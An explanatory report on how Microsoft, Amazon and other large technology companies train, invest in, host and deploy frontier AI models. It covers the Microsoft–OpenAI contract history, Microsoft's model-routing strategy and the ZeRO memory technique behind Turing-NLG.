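# Microsoft, Amazon and other big technology companies as frontier AI developers

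## What big technology companies do in frontier AI

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, exist mainly to build them. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and IBM, by contrast, had large businesses in software, retail, cloud computing, phones or chips long before language models mattered commercially. Korean and Japanese groups that now train their own models, such as LG, Naver, SoftBank and NTT, were also large businesses long before then. These companies' aims in AI depend a good deal on what else they sell.

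A big technology company can have four roles in frontier AI at once. It can train its own models. It can invest in an outside lab, usually by buying shares or lending money that later converts into shares. It can host models on its cloud, running them in its data centers and charging customers to use them. It can also put models into products, such as an assistant inside a word processor or a shopping app.

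Each role has different financial incentives. A company that trains a model spends heavily before it earns anything. An investor gains when the lab becomes more valuable. A host collects a fee whenever a customer runs a model on its machines, almost regardless of whose model it is. A product maker bears the cost of every answer the model generates, so it wants models to be cheap. When one company does all of this, some of its incentives agree and others conflict. Microsoft and Amazon are the clearest examples.

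### Microsoft and Amazon in four roles

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, rents it computing power through the Azure cloud, and builds OpenAI's models into Copilot, the assistant in its office software. The investment gave Microsoft early access to strong models, which gave it something new to sell, and OpenAI's growth fills Microsoft's data centers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ended September 30, 2026, about 11% of the company's total. The shareholding added $480 million to Microsoft's net profit in the spring quarter, according to the Turkish news report *Microsoft, Anthropic yatırımından 3,2 milyar dolarlık kazanç elde etti* (Webrazzi, 2026). Revenue and profit aren't directly comparable, and the figures cover different quarters, but the gap suggests that Microsoft now has at least as much at stake in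 OpenAI as a customer as it has in OpenAI's shares.

Microsoft is also a shareholder in Anthropic, and it trains models under its own MAI label. A contract renegotiated with OpenAI in 2025 left it free to build competing models. Its roles conflict because, as a shareholder, it wants OpenAI and Anthropic to charge well for their models, while as the maker of Copilot it wants to pay as little as it can. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that by July 2026 Microsoft was sending some tasks to MAI models where these were cheaper or where customers needed their data kept in a particular place. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic.

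By November, Microsoft was competing openly with OpenAI. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertised a coding model, MAI Code 2, at about 40% of the price of one of OpenAI's. Microsoft is putting MAI Code 2 into GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026), described the launch as a price war against a long-standing partner.

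Amazon reached the same position through its hosting business. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs Bedrock, a service that lets businesses use models from many developers without running the machines themselves. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed recent additions to Bedrock from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Several of these models compete directly with one another, and all compete with Amazon's own.

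Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has explained why hosting models from several labs is profitable. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes him predicting that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads, with different models standing out in coding, reasoning, speed or cost. Most customers would then use several models, run them close to their existing data, and buy storage, networking and more computing from the same cloud provider. The forecast is plausible, but Jassy has an obvious interest in it. Cloud providers do best when no single lab wins, because a lab with the only model worth having could dictate terms to all of them.

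Amazon invests in the labs it hosts. It held 14.6% of Anthropic when the company's shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It has also completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, a figure that Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* attributes to the Financial Times. Amazon's investment in Anthropic also supports its hosting business. It has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

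Amazon said that more than 400 million customers had used its Alexa for Shopping assistant in the previous 12 months, but it has been less prominent as a developer of AI models. In *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) writes that Amazon seemed stuck in a minor role in model building for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared. In December 2026 it released Ergo, a model for software engineering and for long tasks that an AI system carries out by itself. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that the release fit Amazon's habit of building in-house versions of services it already sells from other companies.

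Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate." Lichtenberg highlighted some specific concerns from the prospectus. The cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. When computing power is short, they might prioritize their own needs or those of rival labs in which they also hold shares. They might also learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them improve their own models.

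A prospectus has to list what could go wrong, so this is not evidence that any cloud company has done these things. Amazon's shares in Anthropic also carry no vote. But Anthropic does depend on the big cloud companies. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, has said that the cloud companies' stakes create the deep conflicts that regulators worried about.

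Big technology companies train their own models even though they depend heavily on those of outside labs. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argued that their stakes in these labs are hedges on their internal AI work. That fits the facts, but the internal work is also a hedge against depending on the labs. If a company's own models disappoint, it still owns part of a lab that succeeded. If the lab raises its prices or moves to another cloud, the company can use its own model, provided the model is good enough.

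### How companies make a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behavior depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion.

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The result is a foundation model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse harmful requests.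 They do this partly with worked examples and partly by reinforcing the model's successful attempts at tasks.

A company need not do both stages alone, so "its own model" can mean quite different things. Microsoft offers Decision-1.1, which it developed on top of Google's Gemma 4 26B A4 model. Apple developed its latest foundation models with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini family, as Charlton (2026) reported in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*. Neither is the same achievement as pre-training a large model from scratch, and both cost less.

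Developers can also borrow from a strong model through distillation. They have that model, the teacher, produce answers or worked solutions, and then train a second model, the student, on them. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, which makes it suitable for phones and high-volume products, and it can perform nearly as well as the teacher on the tasks it was trained on. The teacher's output is a form of synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model instead of written by people. Distillation passes on the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. It can also cause legal trouble, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models.

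Most of the largest models now use a design called mixture of experts (MoE). Much of the model is divided into many sub-networks, called "experts," and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. All the parameters have to be in memory, but the model uses only some of them, the active parameters, for a given token. The name Gemma 4 26B A4 gives both counts, about 26 billion parameters in total and about 4 billion active. A company can therefore announce a huge model that is fairly cheap to run, and comparisons of total size can mislead.

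Active parameters also determine how much arithmetic training takes. Training compute is the number of operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the algorithm works out how to correct it. Take an invented MoE model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

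6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If all 1 trillion parameters were active, the same data would require 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times as much. That would put the model far above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold beyond which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, whereas the version with fewer active parameters falls below it. The estimate is rough. It leaves out failed runs and experiments, and it fits pre-training better than the kind of post-training in which a model generates many attempts at each task. Companies also often don't disclose the number of tokens or active parameters, so outsiders have to guess.

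A company can release a model as a closed model or with open weights. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to servers run by the developer or a host, and never receive the model itself. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weights model, though the licence may restrict their use and the training data and code may not be public. Ergo is an open-weights model, and Amazon (2026) stressed in its announcement that customers can run it on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. Amazon has less control over Ergo than it would over a closed model, which a developer can change or withdraw quickly, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

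### Product reviews, safety research and safety frameworks

In a big company, a responsible AI office does much of the work of deciding whether a finished product is fit to release. It sets rules for AI products and reviews them for harms such as bias, privacy breaches and misuse. If a product team wanted to sell a tool that summarizes job applications, reviewers would ask whether the summaries treat men and women alike, where the applicants' data goes, and what happens when the tool invents a qualification. They might call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm so that engineers can fix the faults before release. Whether the office can also stop a launch varies by company, and is probably the most important thing to know about it.

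A lab's safety research team studies models and training methods, often with no particular product in mind. Its researchers might test whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being evaluated, or look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. They produce experiments, tests and new training methods, while a responsible AI office sets rules and makes decisions about launches. People use "AI safety team" for both, so a report that a company has cut its safety team could refer to either one.

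Microsoft's role depends on who trained the model. When Microsoft builds a feature on an OpenAI model, its reviewers can test the feature, limit who may use it and filter the model's output, but OpenAI has already made the main decisions about training. When Microsoft trains the model itself, it also makes those decisions and cannot rely as much on another company's safety research.

A frontier safety framework is a published company policy that lists dangerous capability levels and what the company will do if a model reaches them. It covers rarer and more severe dangers than an ordinary product review. One such level might be the ability to give a person without scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests new models for that ability and commits to strengthening the safeguards on any model that has it, or to holding the model back. Microsoft and Amazon both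 published frameworks in February 2025. The obvious weakness is that the company usually writes the policy, runs the tests and judges the results itself. Testing before release matters most for models with open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them if a dangerous ability is discovered later.

### The companies in December 2026

Big technology companies other than Microsoft and Amazon have more varied motives for training models. Apple wants AI features that run on its own devices and servers, and it announced the third generation of its models in June 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's third-generation Foundation Models explained*). Nvidia sells the chips that most developers train on, so free models that run well on those chips help its main business. IBM sells software and consulting to other companies. In Korea and Japan, having models that a foreign supplier cannot switch off is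 a more important motive.

| Company | Latest main model or family | Outside investments | Main reason for training models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | MAI-Thinking-1 (2026); MAI Code 2 (November 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cheaper products and less reliance on partners |
| Amazon | Ergo (December 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | A low-cost model that cloud customers can adapt |
| Apple | Apple Foundation Models, third generation (June 2026) | No major stake in a frontier lab | Features on its own devices and servers |
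| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Demand for its chips |
| IBM | Granite family (since 2023) | Smaller stakes, including Hugging Face | Support for its business software and consulting |
| Korean groups | EXAONE (LG, since 2021); HyperCLOVA X (Naver, since 2023) | Anthropic (SK Telecom) | Korean-language models under domestic control |
| Japanese groups | tsuzumi (NTT, since 2023); Sarashina (SoftBank, since 2024) | OpenAI (SoftBank) | Japanese-language models under domestic control |

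## Investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, and choosing among models

When Microsoft or Amazon invests in an AI lab, it provides computing power as well as cash. In return, the lab gives equity and usually promises to spend a large sum on the investor's cloud. A deal can also include a licence to use the lab's models, a share of revenue, and exclusivity (a promise to sell through one cloud only). Microsoft and OpenAI have renegotiated nearly all of these terms since 2019, and the current ones affect which models Microsoft puts in its products.

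### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its technology and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling it. By 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft first disclosed its total commitment, then $13 billion, in a 2024 filing that GeekWire covered. It had paid $11.9 billion of that by June 2026, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP.

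*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows an unusual limit on Microsoft's rights through successive announcements. The rights covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." If OpenAI built such a system, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would end. Nobody knows exactly when a system meets that definition, and the two companies had opposite interests in the answer. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would then lose much of what it had paid for.

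The 2023 agreement replaced the vague definition of AGI with a profit threshold. Willison, citing reporting by The Information, writes that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange measure of intelligence, because a system that outperformed people at most jobs could still fail if it cost too much to run, while a limited but very popular product might pass. The threshold did protect Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and could not plausibly claim to meet it soon.

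The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new corporation, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Such a declaration would also matter less to Microsoft, whose rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if the panel confirmed it. Confirmation would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue share, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

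Until October 2025, the older contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI before 2030, The Decoder reported. The new terms let Microsoft do so alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, they capped the computing power behind those models. The cap was far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so it mattered mostly for the future. Still, it gave Microsoft a reason to train models without OpenAI's technology, since the cap did not apply to those.

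The October terms lasted six months. They allowed OpenAI to sell most products on any cloud, but its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, had to stay on Azure. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a large partnership with Amazon. The same day, Microsoft said in a joint statement with OpenAI that nothing had changed. "Stateless" API calls, in which each request is independent and the server keeps no data afterwards, still had to run on Azure. Amazon was to offer a service that preserves an AI agent's data from one step to the next, but any stateless calls this service made to OpenAI's models would also run on Azure. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, writes that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

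On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the contract again. Microsoft announced that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, though they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence through 2032 became non-exclusive. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison and others read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

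| Term | 2023 agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, until AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products through 2032 in any case | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of revenue | Continue | End |
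| Where OpenAI can sell | API only through Azure | API on Azure, most other products on any cloud | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
| Test for AGI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI declares it, experts verify | No effect on payments or the licence |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not before 2030 | Allowed, with a computing ceiling if it uses OpenAI's technology | No change announced |

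The April announcement of the amendment covered models and products but did not mention research methods or the computing ceiling, so it is unclear whether AGI still matters for either. On the main commercial terms, Microsoft probably gave up less than the loss of exclusivity suggests, because OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. Foley describes the amendment as official approval of what was already happening. Microsoft gained certainty about payments through 2030, and Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts two days after the announcement that this predictability was "a real positive for us."

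### How a capped revenue share works

Neither company has published the rate at which OpenAI pays, but a source told CNBC that it is 20%, as Quartz (2026) reported. The cap applies to the total over several years, so what OpenAI owes in any one year depends on how much it has already paid:

payment = the smaller of (20% × this year's revenue) and (cap − earlier payments).

Without a cap, a hypothetical lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would owe 20% of it, or $10 billion. If total payments are capped at $38 billion and the lab has already paid $32 billion, it pays only the remaining $6 billion, an effective rate of 12%. The next year it pays nothing, however much it earns. If revenue stays at $50 billion, the cap saves the lab $4 billion in the first year and $10 billion in the second.

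The $38 billion in the example is the real cap as reported by The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not verify the figure. If it and the 20% rate are both correct, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue that counts toward it. The cap costs Microsoft nothing until then. After that, Microsoft would benefit from OpenAI's growth only as a shareholder and seller of computing power.

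Before April, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a share of revenue. According to leaked documents described in Windows Report's *Here’s How Much Microsoft is Reportedly Earning from OpenAI Investment*, Microsoft received $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025. An anonymous source told TechCrunch that these were net amounts, after Microsoft had paid OpenAI its share of revenue from Bing and from OpenAI models sold on Azure. Dividing them by 20% would therefore understate OpenAI's revenue.

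### The other stakes, and what regulators found

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic before the current round of very large deals. That investment was worth $60.6 billion by February 2026, according to Parameter, a financial news site. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon has now invested about $18 billion, so it has evidently provided some of the conditional $20 billion.

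Before Anthropic went public, Amazon held its stake partly as preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares if a company is sold or fails, and partly as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Fortune (2026) noted that the conversion terms were undisclosed, which made the stake hard to value from outside. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter that came mainly from its Anthropic preferred stock. Amazon had marked the stock up to a higher price but received no cash.

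The chips may be the more important part for Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, Amazon's own AI processor. Their joint deployment, Project Rainier, uses more than a million Trainium chips, according to an article on the investing platform Webull. Anthropic has also reserved up to 5 gigawatts of capacity under its ten-year spending pledge, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Amazon needs fewer Nvidia chips when customers use Trainium, and a frontier lab's choice of the chip makes it easier to sell to others. Anthropic gets scarce computing power in return, but its engineers have to adapt their software to Trainium, which makes it harder to switch to another chip.

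Anthropic has limited that risk by signing with several suppliers. According to Parameter, it has agreed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years, more than it has promised Amazon. In November 2025 it also committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) puts Microsoft's gain on its small Anthropic stake at $3.2 billion in the spring quarter, several times the profit that Microsoft recorded from its much larger OpenAI stake. Most of the difference comes from accounting. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, but it can mark up the Anthropic stake when new investors pay a higher price, so the comparison is a poor guide to which investment is better.

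Amazon's agreement to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, announced in February 2026 and since completed, followed the same pattern. OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. After the April amendment, Amazon could also sell OpenAI's ordinary API. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reported that Jassy promised Bedrock customers the models within weeks.

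The Federal Trade Commission inquiry that Khan opened had examined an earlier version of these arrangements, in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025, found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be the exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers, make it costly for labs to switch clouds, and give investors sensitive information that rivals lacked. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

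Since then, exclusivity has weakened and labs can now sell almost anywhere, but they have also committed to spend more than ever with their investors. Anthropic has promised Amazon about six dollars of cloud spending for each dollar invested so far, and Microsoft about six for each dollar of its maximum investment. OpenAI's October 2025 promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services is about 19 times Microsoft's $13 billion. These contracts cover different periods, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but the staff's concern about switching costs still seems sound.

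### How Microsoft chooses a model

Microsoft sells access to models through Foundry, its service for companies that build their own AI applications, and lets those customers choose which models to use. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that the catalog had more than 11,000 models and that the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since January. The clothing company Levi Strauss, for example, uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft also uses models in its own products, and in Copilot it makes many of the choices itself.

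Switching models is practical because Microsoft keeps the model separate from what it calls the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and context. A worker's emails, documents and earlier requests stay in Microsoft's systems, and the harness passes the relevant parts to whichever model is handling the task. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts that as a result "every model is substitutable." Microsoft can also combine models from competing labs. On the April call, Nadella gave the example of an Excel user who generates work with Anthropic's Claude Opus and checks it with OpenAI's Codex. A second model from a different developer may catch mistakes that the first would repeat.

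Nadella has named quality, speed, cost and compliance as the criteria for choosing a model. Compliance includes rules about where a customer's data may go. Microsoft's contracts with model developers are also a consideration. Customers see less of them, but they affect costs so much that a model with a higher list price can be the cheaper one for Microsoft. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models without royalties through 2032, so its main expense is the computing power to run them, but it has to pay Anthropic to use Claude. It pays no outside fee for its own MAI models, and many are small enough to be cheap to run, although it has to pay to train them.

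A memo from the summer of 2026 illustrates the effect. Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*, Parikh said this would bring "greater value from our token investment." Yet in June, according to The Stack, Microsoft was making its own MAI-Code-1-Flash the default for Copilot customers. The two choices are compatible because customers had just begun to pay by usage, which favored a cheap model, while Microsoft could give its own engineers a stronger model without paying royalties. The memo still suggests that Microsoft did not yet consider its small coding model good enough for most of its engineers' work.

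The substitutions that Microsoft described in July were mostly of a narrower kind:

- In Excel, MAI-Code-1-Flash handled the most common tasks at a quality comparable to GPT-5.6, at significantly lower cost.
- In PowerPoint, MAI-Image-2.5 cut the cost of the processors that generate images by up to 84%.
- In Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and customer service, MAI-Voice-2-Flash cut processor costs by 89%.
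- In GitHub Copilot, programmers accepted more of MAI-Code-1-Flash's suggestions, and the median number of tokens used fell by 10%.

These are Microsoft's own figures, and it did not publish the full comparisons behind them. The large savings are believable because speech, images and routine spreadsheet work do not need the most capable model. The figures are weaker evidence about harder tasks. Microsoft also reported that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash outperformed Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost, but only in combination with Microsoft's own security harness, so that result does not show how much the model itself contributed.

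By October, Microsoft was promoting Copilot Fusion, which routes work among models. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of that month's call, reports the company's claim that the product matches the quality of frontier models while working up to 40% faster and costing up to 77% less. Nadella said Copilot Fusion ranked second or third on a coding benchmark. Microsoft has a more modest stated aim for the MAI models themselves, which is to approach the capabilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release, at a fraction of the training cost. That plan assumes that other companies will keep building the best models and that Microsoft will keep buying or licensing them.

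### Diversification or a new dependence

Companies have good reason to spread work across suppliers, because prices change, services fail, and the best model for programming in March may not be the best in September. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft is free to choose among the leading models, whereas OpenAI can win over cloud companies only if its own models are at the top. Nadella concluded from a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, that repairing damage caused by one model may require another, and that a company should not depend on a single model that might refuse its requests. Microsoft's own models also improve its bargaining position, even on tasks for which it doesn't use them.

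The critical view is that Microsoft still needs an outside supplier, even though it has added a second. Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July, and very few other labs could take over the hardest work. If Microsoft moves a demanding task from GPT to Claude, it replaces a model it can use royalty-free with one it must buy, from a company in which it has a much smaller stake. The Stack read the June launch of the MAI models as a declaration that Microsoft would not let Anthropic become the new OpenAI. The substitutions so far support that reading for routine tasks. For the most difficult tasks, Microsoft depends on two labs instead of one, which is a limited improvement.

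Switching models also does not reduce Microsoft's growing dependence on OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about 7% of its revenue. Bloomberg estimated that this was around 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, though it had to assume how fast those sales had grown because Microsoft had not updated the total. In the September quarter, Microsoft received another $10 billion from OpenAI, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter over the previous year. Bishop pointed out that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

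Much of this money is OpenAI's computing bill. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to an income statement that Cape Fear Advisors examined. The technology writer Ed Zitron argues that Microsoft is presenting one customer's expenses as growth in AI and would be left with empty data centers if OpenAI faltered. His worry has some support, since OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders early in 2026, according to Foley.

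Zitron's scenario would require demand from everyone else to weaken too. Microsoft reported in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue over the previous year came from customers other than frontier labs, and that it still could not meet demand. Hood described the infrastructure as "pretty fungible," meaning that Azure can run whichever models customers choose. As long as computing power is scarce, Microsoft could probably rent much of OpenAI's share to others. A slump across the AI industry would be more dangerous because OpenAI and other customers would cut their orders at the same time.

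Under the contract, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft stop after 2030, or earlier if they reach the cap, and Microsoft's royalty-free licence runs only through 2032. After that, unless the companies agree to an extension, Microsoft will have to buy new OpenAI models on commercial terms, as it now buys Claude, or have its own capable models.

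## Microsoft Research's language models, from Turing-NLG to Phi

Microsoft was training its own large language models well before Copilot existed. In 2020 and 2021 its researchers built very large models, and for a few months Microsoft had the largest published language model in the world. From 2023 they instead trained models small enough to run on a phone, using text that they had carefully selected or that other models had written. Neither effort produced a frontier model, but both produced methods that stayed in use longer than the models did.

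### Turing-NLG and the memory problem

Microsoft announced Turing-NLG in February 2020. It had 17 billion parameters, compared with 11 billion for Google's T5, 8.3 billion for Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 1.5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2. Microsoft reported record results on two standard tests of predicting text. It gave a small group of academics a private demonstration but did not release the model generally.

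The difficulty was fitting the model into memory. Microsoft trained on Nvidia V100 chips, which held 32 GB each. The parameters alone take up 34 GB at 2 bytes each, and training needs eight times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what a chip has to store for each parameter when it trains with Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting parameters:

- 2 bytes for the parameter, in a low-precision format
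- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction worked out from the latest batch of text
- 4 bytes for a high-precision copy of the parameter, so that tiny corrections don't disappear in rounding
- 4 bytes for a running average of past gradients
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares, which Adam uses to set the size of each step

That makes 16 bytes, of which the last three items, known as the optimizer state, account for 12. For Turing-NLG the total is

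17 × 10⁹ parameters × 16 bytes = 272 GB.

Adding chips does not by itself solve the memory problem. In data parallelism, the simplest way to use many chips, each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, and the chips then average their gradients. With 256 chips, each one would still have to hold the full 272 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that this method ran out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters on a 32 GB chip.

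Nvidia's Megatron-LM software could split each layer of a model across several chips. Splitting Turing-NLG across 16 chips would reduce its memory use to 17 GB per chip. But the chips have to exchange intermediate results in every layer, so using more of them increases the share of time spent on communication. Megatron-LM could not have split this model 16 ways anyway, because each layer had 28 attention heads (units that work side by side) and 28 is not divisible by 16.

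ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, let Microsoft use only four slices. Its 256 chips then formed 64 groups of four, each group holding one copy of the model. The memory on each chip falls in three steps:

1. Slicing leaves each chip with a quarter of the model, or 4.25 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, they need 68 GB, which is still too much.
2. Of that, 51 GB is optimizer state, and it is identical in all 64 groups. ZeRO makes each group store only one sixty-fourth of it, or 0.8 GB per chip.
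3. The parameters and gradients stay on every chip and take up 17 GB. The total is 17.8 GB, which leaves about 14 GB for intermediate results.

After each batch, a chip updates only the parameters whose optimizer state it holds, then sends the new values to the matching chips in the other groups. ZeRO can go further and split the gradients, and then the parameters, in the same way. If P is the number of parameters on a chip after slicing and N is the number of copies of the model, the memory needed is:

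| What ZeRO splits | Bytes per chip | Turing-NLG (P = 4.25 billion, N = 64) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16P | 68 GB |
| Optimizer state | 4P + 12P/N | 17.8 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2P + 14P/N | 9.4 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 16P/N | 1.1 GB |

Microsoft's accounts differ on which version of ZeRO the company used to train Turing-NLG. *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, a February 2020 post, describes splitting only the optimizer state, while Rajbhandari and colleagues write that the gradients were split too. The model fits in memory with either version.

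Neither version adds any communication. Ordinary data parallelism moves about 2P numbers to and from each chip per step, P to add up the gradients and P to distribute the result. With ZeRO, each gradient goes only to the chip that needs it and the updated parameters come back, which is again 2P. Splitting the parameters as well raises the total to 3P, because each chip has to fetch the missing ones twice per step.

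Microsoft estimated that training ran three times as fast as with Megatron-LM alone. Training also needed 256 chips instead of 1,024 for the same batch size. Microsoft released the method in DeepSpeed, a free software library, so its rivals could use it. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that 1,024 chips could hold a model with a trillion parameters. Training that model on 2020 hardware would have taken over a year, so the limit was now computing speed rather than memory.

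### Megatron-Turing NLG

In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia combined DeepSpeed with Megatron-LM to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) report in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that they also kept a high-precision copy of each gradient, which brought the memory to 20 bytes per parameter, or 10.6 terabytes in total.

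They split each layer across the eight chips of a server and divided the model's 105 layers into 35 stages of three layers, each on a different server. One copy of the model occupied 8 × 35 = 280 chips. These were newer Nvidia A100s, and the model took up about 38 GB of the 80 GB of memory on each. A batch passes through the stages in order, so chips in the later stages sit idle until it reaches them. To reduce the waiting, the system cuts each batch into many micro-batches. With m micro-batches and s stages, the chips are busy for a fraction m / (m + s − 1) of the time, or about 80% when there are four times as many micro-batches as stages.

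The researchers trained the model on 270 billion tokens. At the speeds they measured on 2,240 to 3,360 chips, training would take roughly five to seven weeks.

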